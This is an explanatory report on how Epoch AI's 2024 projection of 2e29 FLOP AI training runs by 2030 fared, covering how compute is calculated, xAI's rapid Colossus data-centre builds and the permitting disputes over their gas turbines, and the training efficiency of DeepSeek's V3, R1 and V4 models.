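# How projections of 2030 AI training runs were revised after 2024

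## The August 2024 projection and how a run's size is calculated

In August 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development, estimated that a single AI training run could reach about 2e29 FLOP by 2030. FLOP are arithmetic operations, and 2e29 is a 2 followed by 29 zeros. That is roughly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI looked for physical limits that would break that trend before the end of the decade. It examined electric power, chip production, training data and the delays inside very large clusters, and concluded that all four would probably allow a run of that size. It left open whether anyone would pay for one.

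This estimate, called the 2024 projection below, depends on assumptions about how fast companies build, what arithmetic their chips do, how long they train and how much of their capacity goes into one model. Each assumption is a multiplier in the calculation, so changing one changes the result by a predictable amount.

### What a training run is

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training is the search for good parameter values. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After every batch of text, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and improve at particular skills. One method is reinforcement learning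 (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to how well it does. Training runs on a cluster, a set of networked chips that can share one job. Running a trained model, whether to serve users or to produce the attempts used in RL, is called inference.

Nearly all the computation in a training run consists of multiplications and additions. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s, so FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed.

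A count of operations is easier to compare across years than the number of chips, the price or the length of a run, because a 2024 chip does far more than a 2020 chip, prices change, and the same job takes half as long on twice as many chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, add that a developer can estimate the count before training starts, that outsiders can check it, and that it follows cost. Among 231 language models, those with larger runs also tended to predict text better. But better methods keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and post-training can add a specific skill with little extra compute, so a forecast in FLOP is only a loose guide to how capable the resulting model would be.

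A run's size also depends on which compute is counted. Training compute is the total for the final run that produces a model, including pre-training and post-training. R&D compute also includes experiments, failed runs and the generation of synthetic data (training text that other models write). Not everyone divides the two this way. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, tells developers of the largest models to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but lets them leave out exploratory research.

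### The two standard calculations

The first calculation starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and some steps cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

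The second starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2 FLOP, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters means going back through the model, which takes about twice as much computation, or another 4 FLOP.

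The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. At 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3e24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the run's compute about thirtyfold.

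Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test, since Meta published nearly everything that both formulas need. Meta's Llama Team, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405e9 × 15.6e12 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

For the hardware side, the same paper gives up to 16,384 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. Nvidia puts the chip's peak at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI puts the run at 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. With 40% utilisation:

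16,384 × 989e12 × 0.40 × 6.2e6 ≈ 4.0e25 FLOP

The two estimates are close, though slightly less close than they appear. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with Meta's data on the model family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours for the 405B model. That is somewhat more than 72 days on that cluster and would give 4.4e25. Part of the remaining gap arises because the second formula omits the work of relating distant words in a text to each other. A fuller count that Erben and colleagues cite comes to 4.06e25. Across 23 models where both methods could be used, they found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The European Commission asks only that developers get within 30%. A figure like 4e25 therefore has at most one reliable digit, and it makes little sense to argue over whether a run was 4e25 or 5e25. Such errors are small compared with the change of several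 thousandfold that the projection concerns.

For most leading models, the public knows neither the parameter count nor the number of tokens, so outsiders have to use the hardware formula and guess which chips were used, how many, and for how many weeks. This formula also has the advantage of counting all the cluster's work, including inference during RL.

FLOP counts can mislead because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. An 8-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one, but by the usual convention, which the Commission also follows, each counts as one FLOP. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can thus get up to twice the FLOP from the same chips in the same time. The number format also affects the H100-equivalent,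 the unit that expresses computing capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. For its projected 2030 runs, Epoch AI used the 8-bit speed, about 2e15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent.

### The projection

The trend part of the projection is short. Epoch AI took Llama 3.1 405B as the starting point and a growth rate of 4.1x a year, and six years of growth gave

3.8e25 × 4.1⁶ ≈ 2e29 FLOP

A growth path is a line like this, which starts from a stated model and rises at a stated rate. Over six years, the choice of rate makes a large difference. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. At 5x, the same starting point would lead to about 6e29 FLOP.

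Epoch AI mostly examined whether the world could supply a run of that size. It estimated separately how large a run each of the four constraints would allow in 2030. The ranges are 80% intervals.

| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1–5 GW on one campus, or 2–45 GW across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents available for training | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
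| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, images and video included | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | A minimum time for each batch, which more chips cannot shorten | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

A campus here is one site with one or more data-centre buildings, which need not work as a single cluster.

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips. On a logarithmic scale, 2e29 is in the middle of the power range and near the bottom of the chip range, while the latency range starts at fifteen times that figure. Data was the least certain of the four constraints because nobody knew how much images and video would help a model that mainly handles text. The top of the data range is more than 3,000 times the bottom.

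Epoch AI thought power was more flexible than chip supply, even though power was the first limit, because many companies can build power stations and the United States has added capacity on that scale before. Advanced chips depend on a few firms and on scarce capacity for making memory and for the packaging that joins it to the processor.

### From 27 MW to 6 GW

Epoch AI's example of how 2e29 FLOP translates into electricity demand again starts with Llama 3.1 405B. The model's training cluster of about 16,000 H100s needed 27 MW of facility power, which supplies the whole site including cooling, or 1,700 W per chip. The chip itself accounts for 700 W. Servers and networking roughly double this to give the IT power, which supplies only the computing equipment, and cooling and distribution add another fifth.

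A run of 2e29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. If nothing else changed, it would need 135 GW, several times what all the data centres in the United States were drawing in 2024. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring the figure down:

- Chips would do about 4 times as much work per watt, if efficiency went on improving by 28% a year.
- Training would move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, for a gain of about 2 times.
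- Runs would last about 3 times as long, if they went on lengthening by 20% a year, and the same work spread over more days needs less power at any moment.

Multiplied together these make 24, and

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

or about 6 GW in round numbers. For comparison, a large aluminium smelter, among the most power-hungry plants in existence, takes about 1 GW.

Only the first of the three gains depends on better chips. The H100 could already do 8-bit arithmetic in 2024, and developers choose how long a run lasts. The projected power demand depends heavily on assuming both 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs. It would be about 11 GW with 16-bit arithmetic, and about 17 GW if runs stayed at 72 days, which is more than Epoch AI thought any local grid was likely to provide.

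### Assumptions that later events tested

The assumption about build speed has the most parts. Lead time is the time between deciding to build capacity and having it in use. The lead times that Epoch AI collected were up to two years for a large transformer, an average of five years for a new power plant in the queue to join the grid, and about ten years for a transmission line. Epoch AI judged that a company planning three to five years ahead could obtain much more power than utilities and analysts were then forecasting, but it based its estimate on their forecasts. On that basis, US data-centre capacity would grow by about 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030, with much of it going to uses other than AI. For chips, it assumed that production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The power estimate was deliberately cautious, and a developer who found a way around the grid queue could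 exceed it.

Epoch AI expected 8-bit training to become standard by 2030 and assumed no gains from 4-bit training, which researchers had shown only in limited settings. If 4-bit training worked at full scale and doubled the speed again, the 6 GW in the example would fall to about 3 GW.

The assumed run length was two to nine months, but the projection's figures are not entirely consistent. Three times Llama's 72 days is about seven months, yet Epoch AI also wrote that runs would probably stay under six months unless progress in hardware and software slowed, because training for too long produces a model built on outdated methods. By Epoch AI's own figures, a 5 GW campus would reach about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days and take over 300 days to reach 2e29, which exceeds the nine-month limit. Reaching 2e29 FLOP within that limit would therefore require either more than 5 GW or a run spread over several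 sites, which Epoch AI considered technically feasible.

A fourth assumption is the share of capacity that goes to one run. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company could put about 26% of all US AI data-centre capacity into a single run. If that company divides its chips among several models and many experiments, its largest run shrinks in proportion.

### Feasible runs and expected runs

The remaining assumption is that a company would be willing to pay for the run. Epoch AI treated this assumption differently from the others and did not try to predict whether it would hold, saying that was outside the scope of its analysis. It estimated that the chips for a three-month run of 2e29 FLOP would cost around $200 billion, or about half that if the run took twice as long. It also gave reasons to think such spending plausible. Spending on training runs had been growing about 2.5x a year,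 the press had reported a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a data centre costing up to $100 billion, and the world pays some $60 trillion a year for human labour, part of which capable AI might capture. Epoch AI added that investors could be persuaded if models of the GPT-5 generation earned over $20 billion within a year of release.

So 2e29 FLOP is an estimate of what a determined developer could do, not a forecast of the largest run in 2030. The two are easy to confuse because the growth path arrives at the same number. If the largest run of 2030 is only 2e28 FLOP, the projection could still have been right, as long as the power and chips for a larger run were available and their owners preferred to use them for inference or many smaller runs. The projection would have been wrong if a developer wanted to train at 2e29 FLOP and had the money, but could not get the electricity or chips.

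## Colossus and the speed of building a training cluster

In September 2024, a month after Epoch AI published its projection, Elon Musk's company xAI switched on Colossus, a cluster with six times as many chips as the one that had trained Llama 3.1 405B. xAI had built it in about four months, whereas the projection was based on lead times of several years. Colossus was an early sign of how much of that delay a developer in a hurry could avoid.

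### An old factory and 100,000 chips

A new data centre would have taken 18 to 24 months to build, according to estimates in Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*. xAI instead took over a vacant Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which draws on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when an access road appeared. On 2 September Musk announced that 100,000 H100s had come online over the weekend, after 122 days of work. That figure implies a start in the first days of May, about a week later than the images suggest. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June, but the images show work there before that.

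The cluster then doubled. xAI says this took 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates the 200,000th chip to about 17 February 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000, so xAI presumably counts the 92 days from a later start. By then the site had 278 MW of IT power and about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same peak speed. On the same date xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips, which is good evidence that most of the site could work as one cluster. xAI trained Grok 3 there.

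Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that as of March 2025 Colossus was the most powerful of the 500 systems in their dataset. They estimated that it needed 300 MW and that its hardware cost $7 billion.

### How xAI got around the usual delays

xAI's simplest way to save time was to use an existing building, but it had no similar shortcut for chips. It had to buy them like anyone else, and Fortune noted that doubling Colossus depended on Musk obtaining 50,000 H200s. Still, the cluster's 200,000 chips equal little more than 1% of the about 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated customers had received by late 2025 in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Colossus is therefore weak evidence about the chip constraint in the 2024 projection.

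Electricity was harder to secure because the factory's grid connection could carry only 8 MW, according to Wikipedia, while the first 100,000 chips needed 139 MW of IT power. xAI postponed a larger grid connection and in the meantime burned gas in mobile generators from a supplier called VoltaGrid. The first generators arrived four months before the September start, according to Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects. A city utility document cited by Cleanview shows that xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid by May 2025 and had asked for another 150 MW. If gentic.news is right, the substation for the first 150 MW took 97 days to build, compared with a typical two and a half years.

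xAI also postponed getting permits. Local rules required an air-quality permit only for generators that stayed in place for more than 364 days, according to gentic.news. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that xAI treated its gas turbines as temporary and ran up to 35 of them without a permit for as long as a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center then gave notice of legal action under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the Memphis branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. xAI obtained permits for 15 turbines and removed the rest. Building this quickly meant that people in Memphis lived for about a year with exhaust that no permit limited.

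### Colossus 2

xAI used the same approach for a much larger site nearby. In March 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet and 100 acres of adjacent land, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to 28 February. By late August SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers on the site, enough to cool about 200 MW.

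The first cluster, with about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, was running by 19 October 2025, when Epoch AI put the site at 239 MW of IT power. Its estimate rose to 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed the site at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, the highest figures for any data centre in its database.

The newest figure is from 6 November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Musk had said a new building, Gun Range, would open by the end of that month on a former police and fire training ground. Epoch AI warns that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real capacity could easily be 900 MW or 1,700 MW.

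Even so, these estimates are a better guide than Musk's announcements. In January 2026 he said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI's researchers looked at satellite images and found cooling for about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. They expected the site to reach 1 GW in May, which was roughly right.

The electricity again came from gas turbines, this time at a former Duke Energy power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval. The state allowed the plant to run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, according to SemiAnalysis.

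The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over the turbines for Colossus 2. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, the suit alleges that at least 27 turbines lacked the required permits, with a capacity of 495 MW and potential emissions of about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. No court has yet ruled on whether those figures are correct. xAI mainly argued that turbines on flatbed trailers are mobile and so need no permit. Mississippi's environmental regulator had written in July 2025 that it understood them to be mobile and temporary, but the US Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite position in January 2026. The Justice Department also asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US military relies on xAI's models, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports.

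Judge Debra Brown refused both requests in October 2026 and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She has not yet decided whether to order an injunction while the case continues. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). So far xAI has faced legal trouble and made some concessions, but the dispute has not stopped the site from growing.

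Permits and grid power came later. Mississippi approved a permanent plant of 41 turbines with a combined 1.2 GW in March 2026, and regulators upheld the permit in November after environmental groups appealed. xAI, which is now owned by Musk's company SpaceX, also agreed to remove 69 turbines, by July 2027 according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. By 1 December the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power utility, had connected Colossus 2 to its grid (Skidmore 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that figure. The first chips on the site had by then been running for over a year, so using turbines instead of waiting for the grid saved xAI at least that much time.

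### How long other gigawatt sites took

Epoch AI measures build speed as the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. In November 2025 it gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it tracked. The one-year figure was xAI's planned time for Colossus 2, and the company missed it.

Later data allow a check of three of those sites. The dates below come from Epoch AI's site records for Colossus 2, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* in Indiana and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* in Texas. The records list IT power, so the last two columns depend on a conversion using Epoch AI's default overheads, 1.2 for Amazon's site and 1.4 for the other two.

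| Site | Land clearing | First chips running | Above 1 GW of facility power | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | June 2026 | about 15 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | about 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | about 29 months |

These dates are approximate because good satellite images can be months apart, and because the November date for Abilene is extrapolated from how quickly earlier buildings opened. All three sites reached a gigawatt two to four months later than Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025.

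Colossus 2 reached 1 GW about ten months faster than New Carlisle, and nearly all of that lead came before the first chips were running. xAI needed about eight months to get its first chips running, and Amazon needed about sixteen. xAI then took eight months to reach 1 GW, and Amazon took nine. This fits xAI's use of a ready-made warehouse and trailer-mounted turbines, which save time mostly at the beginning. Skidmore, however, dates the start of operations at Colossus 2 to January 2026 instead of October 2025, which would make xAI's early lead smaller and its later expansion faster, with the same total.

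No other site in the table came close to 15 months. But two years or a little more for a gigawatt, on bare land and by companies that took fewer risks with permits, is also much faster than the queues of 2024 suggested. xAI was also not adding the most capacity overall. According to Latitude Media, Amazon's cloud division added 3.8 GW of data-centre capacity over twelve months and Microsoft 2 GW, against about 1 GW for xAI.

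Part of xAI's method, generating power on site with gas, has spread. Abilene has its own gas plant, and Latitude Media reports that Amazon and Meta are developing large gas plants beside their biggest sites. But if Judge Brown's ruling survives an appeal, other developers in Mississippi will find it hard to copy xAI's practice of running turbines for months before getting a permit. The federal regulator's position suggests that this will be hard elsewhere too.

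There is some dispute over whether xAI itself can keep up this pace. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, written for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) count 3.6 GW under construction for SpaceX at several sites, and think its target of about 13 GW in 2027 is possible. They have identified more than 9 GW of potential capacity. But the potential sites are far from operating, and the January claim about Colossus 2 is a reason to discount the company's dates. Equipment may also run short. The Vanguard USA cites a report from Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, that gives a wait of more than five years for some large gas turbines.

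### What this changed in the projection

In 2026 three sites passed 1 GW, the bottom of the 1–5 GW range that Epoch AI had given for a single campus in 2030, so gigawatt sites did not have to wait until late in the decade. The queue for grid connections was real, but it did not hold back developers who could generate power on site, a possibility that Epoch AI had allowed for.

The standard hardware calculation shows how much compute this makes available. Suppose that all of Colossus 2 worked on one run for 100 days, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation:

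1.475e6 × 1.979e15 × 0.40 × 8.64e6 ≈ 1e28 FLOP

That is one-twentieth of the projected 2e29, but about ten times what growth of 4.1x a year from Llama 3.1 405B would give for late 2026. Capacity has therefore grown much faster than that rate, at least at this site. The figure is an upper limit, though, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use Colossus 2, and its buildings may not all be networked together.

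The largest data centres are still well below 5 GW. When Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* was published, a 5 GW site would have been at least ten times the size of the largest in existence. It would now be about three times the size of Colossus 2, which has roughly 1.7 GW of facility power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 5 GW site would appear in early 2028, but the largest project in Epoch AI's ranking, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, is due to reach only about 2.7 GW of facility power that year.

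It is also unclear whether xAI's method would work at three times the size. Mississippi has permitted 41 turbines for Colossus 2, and a 5 GW site would need about 170 of the same kind. Temporary turbines were useful because a large grid connection arrived less than two years after construction began. No utility has yet supplied several gigawatts to one customer that quickly, and some forecasters argue that larger projects have longer lead times.

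Before Colossus 2 opened, Pilz and colleagues already expected power to be the main obstacle. If the trend they measured continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial facility uses. They suggested that companies might respond by spreading a training run over several sites. Sites of 1 to 2 GW would be large enough, and Colossus 2 is strong evidence that a developer can build one in under two years.

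## DeepSeek's efficiency and what it did to compute forecasts

In December 2024, while xAI was doubling Colossus, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 chips, about 1% of the number Colossus had two months later. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as the leading American models and that the training run cost less than $6 million. Although Colossus had shown that companies could build faster than the 2024 projection assumed, V3 suggested that they might not need to, because a good model might no longer require a giant training run.

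### What V3 and R1 cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 to lengthen the text the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million.

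The $5.6 million figure covers only training compute. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, presumably because many count more than the final run. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was not so different from that of US labs (PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He runs a competitor, but his claim and the $5.6 million could both be true, since R&D compute can be many times that of one final run.

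In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning (RL). It gave no cost for R1 until September, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its cost table lists 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price. An experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and preparing training examples took 5,000. The $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out, though some headlines presented it as the whole cost of the model. The extra training added about 5% to V3's chip-hours.

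### Checking V3's numbers

The formula based on parameters and tokens gives

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6e9 chip-seconds, so each chip averaged

3.3e24 ÷ 9.6e9 ≈ 3.4e14 FLOP/s

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* assumes a peak 8-bit speed of 1.5e15 FLOP/s for DeepSeek's chips, which makes the utilisation about 23%. If the chips had the H100's full 8-bit speed, it would be 17%. Both figures are low for language models.

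Many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding part of the cost. If DeepSeek had left out a large share of its chip-hours, the utilisation calculated from the reported figure would probably have been implausibly high. Epoch AI concluded that the reported numbers were, if anything, high for a model of this design. The check is incomplete because it relies on DeepSeek's own token count, but anyone can confirm the parameter counts from the published model.

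DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the FLOP and less than a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that V3 outperformed every other open model. Both companies got about 1.2e18 FLOP from each chip-hour, even though DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic and Meta used 16-bit. DeepSeek therefore saved chip-hours by needing fewer FLOP, not by getting more FLOP out of each chip.

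### How the techniques work

Mixture of experts accounts for most of the reduction in FLOP. V3 divides most of its layers into 257 smaller networks called experts. One expert processes every token. The software scores how well each of the other 256 matches the token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for each token, so V3 needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that used them all.

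The cluster must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, and the chips have to exchange much more data. DeepSeek spread the experts over groups of 64 chips, so tokens often had to travel from one chip to another and back. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic used the slower network between servers, just sending the tokens to their experts would take 11 days, and all the transfers together could take longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to four servers and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was moving. It also had to keep the experts evenly busy, so after each training step the software made overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underused ones slightly more likely.

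**Multi-head latent attention** mainly saves memory. To generate a new token, a model uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values. Chips store these in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them, and the cache grows with the text. V3 compresses each token's keys and values into one short list of numbers, stores only that list and a small item recording the token's position, and reconstructs what it needs later. This shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

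Multi-head latent attention takes extra arithmetic in return. Epoch AI estimates that when V3 generates text, attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B. So the method helps with inference, including the text generation that RL requires, but it does not explain why V3's pre-training took so few FLOP.

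8-bit training speeds up the chips without changing the number of operations. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values, so software normally rescales a whole array to fit that range, and one unusually large value can then push the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled small groups separately, in strips of 128 numbers for the data passing through the model and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

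Adding up thousands of 8-bit products also introduced errors, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision during the addition. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the errors reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums into 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. It also kept the most sensitive operations, including attention, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error in predicting text stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

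The 2024 projection already assumed 8-bit training by 2030, so V3 was early support for that assumption and not a further gain to add to the projection. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* suggests that 8-bit training could be standard by around 2028. But V3 also suggests that the gain may be smaller than expected. DeepSeek trained in 8-bit and still got no more work from a chip-hour than Meta did at 16 bits, presumably because the traffic between experts used up the advantage. If that happened in every large run, the projection's example would need about 11 GW instead of 6 GW. However, DeepSeek had slower links than American developers have, so V3 is probably close to a worst case.

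### The argument of January 2025

R1 caused technology shares to fall as investors around the world dumped them, worried that cheaper models would threaten the dominance of AI leaders including Nvidia (CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). If a few million dollars could buy a model close to the best, there seemed little reason to spend billions, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

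In testimony for a US House committee, Gregory Allen wrote that many media and policy commentators in both countries had mistakenly taken DeepSeek as proof that advanced AI does not require huge numbers of chips. The view was still common in September 2025, when ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* said the Nature paper appeared to have "completely shot down" Amodei's projection that a model could cost over $100 billion to train. But ITPro relied on the $294,000 figure, which is only a small part of what it cost to make R1.

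Amodei argued that efficiency leads developers to spend more on training. When methods improve, a developer can train the same model for less money or a better model for the same money. He thought the better model was worth so much that developers would put all the savings into it and then spend even more. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he predicted that several companies would soon make models of V3's quality cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones.

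He also disputed that V3 was a surprise. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports his estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality had historically fallen by about 4x a year. V3 came out somewhat less than a year after the American models it resembled, so he expected it to cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, which would halve the expected cost. By his estimates, a model eight times cheaper would be on trend. The factor of two is his own judgement, however, and his company had an interest in persuading people that large training budgets still made sense.

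The disagreement is mostly about demand. Better methods reduce the compute needed if customers want a fixed level of ability, but make every FLOP more valuable if customers will pay for each further improvement. Either way, DeepSeek could affect only whether anyone wanted a run of 2e29 FLOP, not whether one was feasible.

Companies kept building after the fall in share prices. xAI started on Colossus 2 within two months, and work continued at New Carlisle and Abilene. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, while the capacity to run models on agentic work, meaning tasks of many steps, had grown 4.6x. Each unit of computing power could therefore run much more of this work, yet companies continued to buy more computing power.

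This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that cheap models would make demand for chips collapse. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's explanation, because the companies might have spent just as much if DeepSeek had never existed. He was also talking specifically about training, and new chips can be used for inference instead.

### How quickly methods improve

The rate of algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Estimates of it differ so much that they support almost any conclusion about how much compute a given ability will need in 2030. Amodei cites a paper by his team from 2020 that put the rate at about 1.68x a year, and thinks it has probably sped up a great deal since. His figure of 4x a year is for cost. Over the six years of the 2024 projection, the difference is enormous:

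| Annual gain | Gain over six years | Compute in 2030 to match 2e29 FLOP with 2024 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | about 22x | 9e27 FLOP |
| 4x | about 4,100x | 5e25 FLOP |

At the higher rate, a run only slightly larger than Llama 3.1 405B would produce in 2030 what would have taken 2e29 FLOP in 2024. Anyone satisfied with that level of ability would have a strong reason not to do a giant run. For a developer that wanted the best possible model, 2e29 FLOP would be thousands of times as effective as the projection's readers might have supposed. It is doubtful, though, that gains measured over a year or two can compound like this, and a method that helps at one scale may help less at another.

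Comparing two models is a poor way to measure the rate of efficiency gains. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took about a twelfth of the FLOP to train. That would imply a gain of several hundredfold a year, which is far too high to be credible. Mixture-of-experts models like V3 already existed when Meta trained Llama, but Meta used a different design, so some of the gap reflects that choice and not progress made in those five months.

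DeepSeek's next generation of models gives a much slower rate. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. They are the company's first with a new architecture since V3, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The last column uses the standard formula, so it covers only pre-training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute |
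|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8e25 FLOP |
| V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 FLOP |

Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, a later model built on V3's design, on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek lists, though most of the differences were small. V4-Flash took about three-quarters of V3's compute, so in roughly a year and a half DeepSeek reduced compute by a factor of 1.3 and gained a little quality. If efficiency had improved 4x a year, the reduction would have been about eightfold.

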